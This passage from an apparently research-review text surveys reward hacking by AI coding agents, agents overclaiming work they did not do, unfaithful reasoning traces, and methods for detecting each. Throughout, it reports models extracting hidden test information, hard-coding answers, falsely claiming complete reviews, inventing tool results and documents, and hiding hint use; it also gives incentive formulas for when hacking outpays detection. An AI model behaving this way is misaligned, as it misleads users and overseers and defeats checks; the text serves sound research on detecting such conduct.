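The method also depends on keeping the tests hidden. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. In another task, it obtained hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

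Model judges did better in EvilGenie. Each judge read the problem and the final program, much as CriticGPT did, and classified the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the fair problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human reviewers every time, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. However, the comparison included only 12 confirmed hacks, and the reviewers mostly looked at submissions that a judge or an automatic check had already flagged, so a hack that none of them flagged would probably not be counted as a miss.

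GPT-5's two misses both involved a problem with a wrong test case, and the judge had not seen the tests. A judge without the tests can mistake code written to match the wrong answer for an honest error. This is direct evidence that a critic sometimes needs the tests as well as the task and the code.

Cheating is much harder for judges to detect in larger projects. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read the records of runs that had passed impossible tasks. They caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems. On software repairs, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one case, the task was to replace outdated option names in the web framework Django, but the altered test required an outdated name to take precedence over its replacement. The agent wrote code to satisfy the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". The judge accepted this, although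 the change defeated the purpose of the task.

These rates can serve as *q* in the incentive formula. If a judge that catches 65% of special-cased repairs were the only safeguard in training, special-casing would still earn more reward on average than honest attempts on any task that honest attempts solve less than 35% of the time. With a judge that catches 42%, that threshold would rise to 58%. The real figures would differ, since Zhong and colleagues measured detection on finished models, and training against a judge could teach a model to write better excuses.

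*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on a wider variety of hacks. Its TRACE benchmark has 517 trajectories, of which 249 are clean and the rest contain hacks. The hacks fall into 54 categories, ranging from altered tests to code padded with comments to satisfy a style checker. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read trajectories one at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

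Deshpande and colleagues describe this score as the share of hacks detected, but they define it as a macro F1 score. F1 combines the share of hacks a judge finds with the share of its hack verdicts that are right, and macro F1 averages this with the same measure for clean trajectories. Hacks and clean trajectories were almost evenly split, so the 45% is lower than the roughly 50% that tossing a coin would score. Calling everything clean would score about a third. Some judges were too cautious about reporting hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it read trajectories one at a time, but it missed many hacks. Judges also tended to accept a hack if the user in the trajectory had accepted the result, or if the agent had been open about what it was doing.

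Comparing trajectories probably helps because the clean ones show the judge what ordinary work looks like, and the judges did better when more of the trajectories in a group were clean. Reinforcement learning already produces groups of attempts at the same problem, so a critic used in training could read them together. But TRACE doesn't show how well this would work on natural errors, because its hacks were in effect planted. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories from a description of the hack each should contain, and three software engineers rejected about a fifth of them.

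The agent's reasoning can also help reveal hacks. Bercovich and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to score the Terminal Wrench trajectories for suspicious behaviour. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate runs, it caught 82% of the hacks. It caught 44% when the agent's reasoning and comments were removed, leaving only the commands and their results. An agent told to hack is likely to discuss hacking as it works, so the 82% may overstate how many natural errors would be caught, since some leave no sign in the reasoning trace.

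How much a critic must read depends on the hack. In 409 of the 681 BaitBench runs that both judges called hacks, at least one judge considered the shortcut directly visible in the submitted code, and the lines the judges cited made up a median of 8.7% of the program. In one BaitBench task, the correct labels are random, so the only way to score consistently above 50% is to fit the public test set. Both judges found hacking in 41 runs of this task, and in all 41 the evidence came from the trajectory.

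### When the task is ambiguous

Special-casing may sometimes be legitimate. Programmers learn what a user wants partly from tests, and when the description is vague, the tests may be their only guide. The nine unfair problems in EvilGenie are examples. In some, several answers are valid but the tests accept only one, and in others a test contradicts the description. In at least one problem, the accepted answer is so arbitrary that an agent can hardly pass without hard-coding it or changing the tests.

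Codex hard-coded on four of these nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for reliable rates, but the agents hard-coded far more often than on the fair problems, where they did so in four of 435 runs. On comparable impossible contest problems, where the tests require a wrong answer, Gabor and colleagues put the cheating rates at around 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that models may be more likely to hard-code a valid answer than a wrong one. The two benchmarks also gave different instructions, which could account for part of the gap.

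Clear instructions reduce this behaviour but do not always end it, so ambiguity is not the whole explanation. Zhong and colleagues tried four wordings on contest problems with contradictory tests. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all tests, which was impossible. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from as high as 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% of the problems. On software repairs, stricter wording lowered the rate less, from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1.

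BaitBench supports the same conclusion. Its basic instructions did not mention generalisation, so an agent could reasonably have thought it was allowed to look up a group's earlier values. Prasad and colleagues repeated the runs with a rule that named this and other shortcuts and told the agent not to count a score obtained through them as a success. Reward hacking fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Agents that hacked under both sets of instructions were more likely to call the shortcut invalid under the stricter rule, but they still submitted it.

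METR had also tried to rule out misunderstanding in advance by testing the tasks on people and agents to make sure the instructions were clear, according to its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Even so, METR noted in 2026 that a task's exact wording can influence how often a model cheats.

Ambiguity therefore explains some special-casing, and perhaps most of the special-casing on the unfair EvilGenie problems, but agents also special-case when the instructions plainly rule it out. A critic has to tell these situations apart. In one EvilGenie submission, the program computed its answers correctly, then used special cases to print certain numbers with the exact decimals that the tests required. GPT-5 called this a hack, but the human reviewers disagreed because the special cases affected only the formatting and the program still solved the problem.

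An agent that finds a faulty test can also report it instead of coding around it. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory software repair tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Similarly, a critic that cannot tell whether the user would accept a special case can report the special case and let the user decide.

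## Reports that claim work the agent did not do

An agent that special-cases a function usually leaves evidence in the code, but an agent that runs only a fifth of the tests and says it ran them all leaves none there.

### What counts as overclaiming

An agent overclaims when it reports an action or a degree of completion that its own trajectory contradicts. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that misreads dates and then run all 200 of its tests. The agent fixes the program, runs only the 40 tests in one folder, and reports that all 200 pass.

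The report is still an overclaim even if the other 160 tests would have passed, because an overclaim is defined by whether the agent did what it reported. An agent that runs all 200 tests and reports that 12 failed has produced a wrong result but an accurate report. If the report also states that 1900 was a leap year, that claim is a hallucinated fact, which a critic can refute without seeing the trajectory.

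An agent lies only if it knows that its statement is false. The agent in the example may have mistaken the summary of 40 tests for a summary of the whole suite. Smyth and colleagues leave intent out of their definition, so a critic doesn't have to guess at it.

Some false reports look deliberate. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) describes an agent that searched for the dose of a blood thinner, logged "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents, also contains cases in which an agent recognises how much of the work is done and still claims to have done more. Models can also lie about things other than their own work. Anthropic found that, when instructed to in a system prompt, its model Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert claims it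 knew to be false.

Researchers draw the boundary in different places, which makes their rates hard to compare. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(trajectory, goal)

where Φ is 1 if the task appears complete and 0 if it does not. The condition holds only when the report indicates success and the trajectory shows failure, so it would miss a false test count in a job that succeeded. Yang and colleagues use a broader category, unfaithful reporting, which includes statements that go beyond what the records support as well as statements that the records contradict.

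### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure overclaiming on tasks that agents could have finished. In each task, they asked the agent to write a one-page brief on a collection of files and to explain how it scoped its review. They planted defects in the files, such as a disabled fraud alarm, to see what an incomplete review would miss.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
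| --- | --- | --- |
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

Eight proprietary models ran in their own companies' command-line software, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs. Every collection fits within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model, so context limits don't explain why those models skipped files.

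A file counts as touched if the agent sees, in a tool result, at least one line that appears in no other file. Opening the file is usually enough, and so is a search that returns such a line, but seeing only the file's name is not. Reading by subagents, the helper agents some models delegate work to, also counts.

In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. A language model then compared the agent's final reply and saved report with the list of touched files. The agent admitted the gap in 152 of these runs, did not mention it in 213 (27.5%), and falsely claimed a complete review in 409 (52.8%). Smyth and colleagues call both the silent and the false reports misleading, and together these account for 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

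| Model | Runs | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| All twelve models | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Claude Opus 5, for example, touched every file in 39 of its 100 runs. In 36 of the 61 incomplete runs (59%), it falsely claimed a complete review. It mentioned the gap in the other 25, so its misleading rate is also 59%, the lowest of the twelve models. GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96.2%.

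Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but stayed silent in 54. Silence misleads a user who asked about the scope, but it does not contradict the trajectory, so the 52.8% figure is the better measure of strict overclaiming.

In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 files but reported that it had read all of them in full. Opus 5 told a user that it had read all 221 modules of a payments service and that this was "not a sample". It had skipped 46 of them, including one with a defect that its review missed.

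A report can also conceal a gap with a true statement. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file does not show the agent its contents, and the agent never saw the contents of 85 of the files. Other reports described precisely what the agent had left out. In another proof review, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named 113 unread proofs as the main gap.

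The touch criterion is lenient, since reading one line of a long file is enough to count the file as touched. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs when it had read 57% of the lines. The benchmark does not count this as an overclaim, because some part of every file had reached the agent. False claims about reading are therefore probably more common than the benchmark's figures suggest.

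Claude Opus 4.8 classified the reports. When Smyth and colleagues had it judge every incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report contained a false claim or merely an omission, so the 80.4% total is more stable than the split between those two categories. However, repeating the judgements would not reveal errors that the judge makes consistently.

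Smyth and colleagues also made the tasks unusually demanding, with large collections and evidence spread across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long reviews and don't measure how often agents overclaim in general.

### What incomplete reviews missed

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects. That is about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file, even though many of those agents had not read every line.

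This ratio does not show that overclaiming makes agents miss defects. Agents that admitted a gap missed a larger share (76.8%), partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where defects were especially hard to spot. Reading the relevant lines mattered most. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and 1.8% of the others. A false claim does harm later, when the user sees no reason to check the files again.

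Some agents read a defective passage and still certified the file. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a defective proof to check, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change. In those runs it also reported that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. The trajectory would show that the agent opened the file, so a critic would have to read the proof to catch the false claim.

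Smyth and colleagues also tested whether delegation helps, using six of the models in another 1,200 runs. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%. However, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the researchers conclude that delegation does not improve honesty. But the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, so the number of misleading reports still fell, from about 276 to about 183 out of 600.

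### Failed tasks that agents report as done

Guo and colleagues tested whether agents disclose that a task is impossible, using 11 models and 200 tasks of five types. In one type, the agent has to answer a question from a file, but the tools for reading files are broken. On average, agents answered without disclosing the problem in 62.5% of cases, with rates from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In another type, the requested file is unreadable, but a file with a similar name is available. Agents used that file without saying so in 53.6% of cases.

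The most elaborate deceptions occurred when the agent was supposed to download and analyse a document that did not exist. In 45% of these cases, the agent wrote a document and passed it off as the real one. Guo and colleagues did not count a case if the file or the reply contained any hint that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labelled them as synthetic, so its rate was zero.

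Routine formatting instructions made concealment more common. When the instructions for the reading tasks required a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice letter, GLM-4.5 failed to report the problem in 87.5% of cases, compared with 52.5% without the requirement. A format with no place for "I could not open the file" may push an agent towards giving an answer. In another comparison, telling GLM-4.5 not to guess and to report any problems reduced concealment from 77.5% to 30.0%.

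Agents also report success on tasks they could have completed but didn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 616 of these failures (35.6%, or 6.2% of all conversations), the agent claimed success in its closing message. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer about a $686 refund that does not appear in the database.

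This error made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Agents may be less likely to claim success when the customer can see the result, but telecom was the only domain of this type, so other differences could explain the low rate.

A false success can be consistent with the trajectory. If an agent changes the wrong booking and reports that the change succeeded, it fails the task, but the trajectory does show a change. Advani identified false successes from the final score and the wording of the closing message, so the 616 cases could include mistakes like this. To catch them, a critic also has to compare the change with the customer's request.

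### Results from tools that never ran

The easiest overclaim to verify is a tool result reported without any tool call. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. The share of runs with this error ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open-weight model. These are lower bounds, because the counting rules missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged.

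Much of the problem came from the software that ran the models. A model was supposed to write a tool call, wait for the result and then write its final answer. Some models wrote the call and the answer together, with an invented temperature or appointment in place of the tool's result. The software gave priority to the final answer, so it ended the run without executing the call. This explains 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model used no tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a dedicated interface for tool calls.

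The rates therefore describe combinations of model and software. Invented results can also easily pass a check that ignores the trajectory. A crude scoring rule that looked for words from the task description in the answer marked 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers correct. Gurram also scored the same runs with a program that checked the tool calls and compared the reported values with the tools' real output. That program marked 5.6% correct.

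Human annotators made the same mistake. Three of them labelled 100 runs, seeing only the task description and the agent's answer, and the majority accepted eight answers from agents that had run no tool. A simple program with access to the trajectories could have flagged these eight by checking whether they contained any tool results.

### False claims in real development work

Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They began with claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. They sorted 339 of these claims into eleven subtypes in four categories. A claim can belong to more than one category.

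| Category | Claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reports "Done", but it sent the changes to a different branch from the one the user's request concerned |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reports 14 pending tasks when its own directory listing shows 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent names one component as the cause of silent audio without having isolated it |
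| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent says a fix is part of a proposed change that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

In most of these cases, the agent had done real work before it wrote the report. In the first example, it had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the changes were in the wrong place. A critic that looks only for invented actions would miss errors like this.

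Overstated success has three subtypes. In 110 claims, the agent said something was complete when a required part was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle. In 56, it treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result.

The agent that failed to create a user's missing database tables made the third kind of claim. It reported that it had added calls to a routine that sets up the database, and that the tables would therefore exist.

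The edit recorded in the trajectory confirms the first claim. The second is false because the routine discarded every command it was supposed to run. A critic that only compared the report with a list of edits would probably accept both claims. It could reject the second by reading the routine, or at least question it by checking whether any result in the trajectory shows that the tables exist.

In the cases where Yang and colleagues could trace what happened next, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer than the rest.

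Admitted errors don't show how often agents make false claims, since many false claims go unnoticed or unadmitted. Yang and colleagues therefore annotated 435 work reports from a separate random sample of sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and two or more in 100 of those. The true share could be higher, because the total includes reports with some claims that the records were not enough to confirm or refute. The developers volunteered to log their sessions, so they may not be typical users.

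The 37.24% figure covers more kinds of false claim than OverclaimBench's 52.8%, and its denominator includes reports on finished work, so the two are not interchangeable. Yang and colleagues also cite evidence that inaccurate self-reporting makes up a growing share of agents' errors.

### Why agents overclaim

A common explanation is that training rewards reports that look complete. Suppose an agent has done half of a long review. A grader that sees only the report can't tell whether the review was finished, so it may score a confident claim of completion higher than an honest statement that half the files remain. Training then makes such false claims more likely.

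The incentive formula for special-casing applies here too, with the reward for an honest admission, *h*, in place of the chance that an honest attempt passes. For an agent that has not finished the work, overclaiming pays as long as

1 − *q* > *h*

where *q* is again the probability that a check catches the false claim. Developers can therefore improve the check or reward honest admissions of failure.

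OpenAI appears to have used the second approach. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, which Smyth and colleagues cite as evidence that agents claim actions they never took. They report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. To correct this, OpenAI trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure.

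Training against deception may not help far beyond the kinds of task used in that training. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a document that did not exist, it always disclosed the problem, and they think this is probably a result of OpenAI's training against deception. But when the file-reading tools were broken, it answered without saying so in 62.5% of cases. The three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after introducing this training, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs.

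Incentives during the task also matter. *DecepEval* tested agents under neutral conditions and under pressure, such as a warning that they would be penalized immediately if they honestly reported that they had not modified the code. Deception was more common under pressure in all three kinds of task. This shows that trained agents respond to penalties for honesty, but it doesn't show that training taught them to overclaim.

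Smyth and colleagues did not test the training explanation, and they offer an alternative. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did the work they reported, doing the work and claiming to have done it were always rewarded together. An agent might then have learned only to make the claim, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks. Researchers could compare the explanations by training copies of a model on tasks that the copies sometimes fail to finish, grading some copies on the report alone and others on both the report and the trajectory. If the two groups overclaimed equally often, grading on the report alone would be an unlikely cause.

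OpenAI's account of o3 is so far the most direct evidence that graders cause overclaiming in a commercial model. OpenAI can see its own training process, but outsiders cannot check its conclusion. Qwen-AgentWorld learned to add assurances of success that raised its judge's scores, which makes the mechanism plausible. However, that model was predicting what tools would return, not reporting on its own work.

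Developers have also begun to measure overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card, that model's rate of dishonest code summaries was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

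In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs (73.6%). Both results could be right, since the tests differ and a model that summarises its code honestly may still overstate how much it has read.

### What a critic needs to catch it

Yang and colleagues used their findings to build FaithDetector, a critic for work reports that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It is given the complete report and the relevant earlier conversation and tool records. It identifies the claims it can check, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with reasons and evidence. A critic that receives only a question and a block of code has neither the report nor the records. FaithDetector is not given anything that happened after the report, such as the user's complaint, so it could work as soon as an agent delivers its report.

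Yang and colleagues tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. It reached a macro F1 score of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Both versions had the full report and trajectory, so the gap probably comes from FaithDetector's detailed instructions, which use the four categories to tell the model what to check. FaithDetector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 59.7% for the simpler version. Of the claims it flagged, 90.9% were unfaithful, compared with 78.8% for the simpler version.

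Only FaithDetector caught an agent's false claim that a list had "infinite scroll", which means that more items appear as the user scrolls down. The code required the user to press a "Load more" button instead. In another case, FaithDetector was too strict. An agent said that an installation command had generated a particular file, as that command normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed, but the annotators had accepted it.

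Advani's results are much less encouraging. Five language models read tau2-bench conversations, including the tool results, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification did not raise the best score. The judges tended to take confident closing messages as evidence of success.

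A simple classifier trained on the frequencies of words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on new tasks. Reviewers who examined the 10% of conversations it ranked as most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. But about half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. The score also fell below 0.7 when Advani trained the classifier on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. It had learned how agents in a particular setting write when they fail, so it is better suited to choosing conversations for review than to deciding whether a claim is true.

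Several differences could explain why FaithDetector did so much better than Advani's judges. It uses a newer model and checks claims one at a time, while the judges gave one verdict on the whole task. The studies also determined the correct answers differently. Advani's labels depend partly on the final state of the database, which the conversation may not fully reveal. Yang and colleagues' annotators worked from the same records as FaithDetector, and the test excluded claims that those records could not settle. The 93.06% therefore applies to claims that a careful reader could decide from the trajectory. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

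Detection may become harder if developers train agents against these critics. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure to sound like confident reports of success, which changed the verdicts of both the judges and the simpler detectors in roughly 20–25% of cases. Yang and colleagues suggest training agents with claim-level feedback from a detector, but warn that agents might learn to evade an imperfect detector.

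## Reasoning traces that leave out how the answer was reached

A critic can check a work report against the trajectory, but it has no similar record for checking a reasoning trace, which is usually the only written account of how the model reached its answer.

### Why correct lines are not enough

Suppose a user asks how long a stone takes to fall 20 metres, gives four options, and adds that they think the answer is B, 2.0 seconds. Without that remark, the model usually forgets a factor of two and chooses C, 1.4 seconds. With it, the model first gets 1.4 seconds, then writes "wait, let me check that", restores the missing factor and answers B. The corrected working and the answer are both right. But the model rechecked its work only because its first result disagreed with the user, and the user's remark does not appear in the trace.

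In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) asked a model how many irregular triangles can be formed from the corners of a cube, and put the correct answer, 24, in front of the question as if it were a problem number. The model first reached a different result, then corrected itself and answered 24. Without the number, it answered 48 and did not correct itself.

A contractor cannot plant this error by changing a line, because every line in an unfaithful trace can be true. Replacing 9.8 with 8.9 in the falling-stone calculation produces a false line, which a critic can find by checking the arithmetic. The contractor could come closer by deleting a line, such as a statement that the model is relying on the user's remark. But someone would first have to establish that the remark mattered. The remaining text would also still come from a model that mentioned the remark,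 so it may not resemble a trace in which the model never did.

### The hint test

Researchers usually measure unfaithfulness by giving the model a hint and checking whether the trace mentions it:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and record its answers.
2. Ask each question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
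4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

If 40 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and 10 of those 40 traces acknowledge the hint, the faithfulness rate is 10/40, or 25%. The rate excludes the other 60 questions because the hint had no visible effect on them. Some of the 40 answers might have changed without the hint, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If four of the switches happened for that reason, and none of those four traces mentions the hint, the rate among the answers the hint changed is 10/36, or about 28%.

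The approach goes back to the 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as evidence against a simple causal picture, in which the question determines the trace and the trace alone determines the answer. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.)

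Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

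Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and similar hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, not counting a hint that only reordered the options. He checked in two ways whether each trace acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent the remaining traces to three model judges.

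| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
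| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint produced the largest disagreement. A trace that quotes the professor and then presents an independent derivation passes the keyword search, but Sonnet may classify it as reasoning that does not depend on the professor. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by keywords and judges, at 98.9%, but seventh by Sonnet, at 68.3%.

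As judged by Sonnet, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests the score was higher because his hints were more explicit, his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and the provider may have updated the model. Part of the improvement since 2025 may therefore come from differences in the tests rather than in the models.

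Whether a model acknowledges a hint also seems to depend on the hint's purpose. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may be more likely to comment on a hint that looks wrong or improper than on one that helps.

A critic that reads only the final answer will miss far more than one that reads the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to classify 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4%, the trace mentioned the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. By the keyword standard, only the traces in the smaller group are unfaithful, but users who see only the answer would not learn of the hint in either group.

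### Cutting the trace short

The agents in BaitBench often named the shortcut they were taking, but other models hack without leaving any sign in the trace. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained models to do this by planting loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears before the question as a problem number | Any negative number earns full reward |
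| Programming | The prompt contains a full solution, tells the model not to use it, and asks the model to say so if it cheats | Any program that contains the keyword `else` earns full reward |

They used reinforcement learning to train small models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on tasks with loopholes. They trained other copies on the same tasks without the loopholes. They called a model a hacking model once it earned more reward than the copy trained without the loophole.

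The researchers labelled individual responses using a counterfactual test, which repeats a run with one condition changed. For the prompt loopholes, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and labelled the original response a hack if the model had succeeded with the correct hint but failed with the wrong one. For the reward loopholes, they ran the same response through a checker without the loophole.

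Their detection method, the truncated-reasoning test, relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem. (They named it TRACE, but it has no connection with Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.) The test cuts the trace off at various points and makes the model answer immediately. For mathematics, it samples five answers at each cut and calculates their average reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

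score = ∫₀¹ *r*(*f*) d*f*

where *r*(*f*) is the average reward when the model has only the first fraction *f* of its trace. Suppose an honest model earns nothing until it has 80% of its working and full reward after that. Its score is 0.2. A model that copies the problem number can earn full reward from the first line, for a score of 1. The test flags a response as a hack if its score is above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

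Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model that had trained on hinted problems, using problems with and without hints. For mathematics, the truncated-reasoning test reached an F1 score near 1.0, while Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model that read the traces, levelled off at about 0.7. For programming, the test scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model reading the traces stayed below 0.1. In its programming traces, the tested model gave plausible explanations of solutions it had copied, even though the prompt had asked it to say when it cheated.

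The readers were fairly weak by current standards, so a newer critic might do better. Some traces also contained signs of the hack. In one example of the negative-number loophole, the model concludes in its trace that *n* is 22 but gives −22 as its final answer, a mismatch that a reader can see without knowing about the loophole. However, Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that increasing the reader from 14 to 72 billion parameters helped only slightly, and that hacks by stronger models were harder to detect.

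The test can also help developers find loopholes they don't know about. The researchers put hints in about a quarter of the training problems, then divided the model's responses into two groups by score. A language model compared the groups and identified the problem numbers as the likely loophole. When the researchers grouped the responses by the trace reader's verdicts instead, the comparison did not reveal the loophole.

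The test works less well when a model can guess the answer, as in multiple-choice questions, or already knows it but keeps writing. An early answer then earns the reward even if the model used no loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that if developers penalized high scores during training, models would learn to hack in ways that show up only when the trace is complete, but they did not try this.

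### Comparing gradients

A second method uses the gradient of a response, which describes how to adjust each of the model's parameters slightly to make that response more likely. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, propose that honest solutions and hacks produce different patterns in these adjustments, even if the traces look alike.

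A full gradient has one number for every model parameter, so the method calculates a smaller one. It selects the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, adds a small set of extra parameters to each, and calculates the gradient for only those added parameters. A random projection then compresses this gradient to 1,024 numbers, which form the response's fingerprint.

A clustering program sorts the fingerprints into two groups. To find out which group contains the hacks, GPT-5.3, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 most typical responses in each. Every response then gets the score

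*S* = e^(−*d*ₕ) / (e^(−*d*ₕ) + e^(−*d*ₙ))

where *d*ₕ is the squared distance from its fingerprint to the centre of the hacking group and *d*ₙ is the squared distance to the centre of the other group. A score above 0.5 means that the response is closer to the hacks.

Wang, Pham and colleagues used the same hinted mathematics and programming tasks, with labels from the wrong-hint test. They added AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic problems in which they planted no loophole but a model can get the right answer by guessing. These are the approximate F1 scores during the part of training when hacking was present but not yet dominant:

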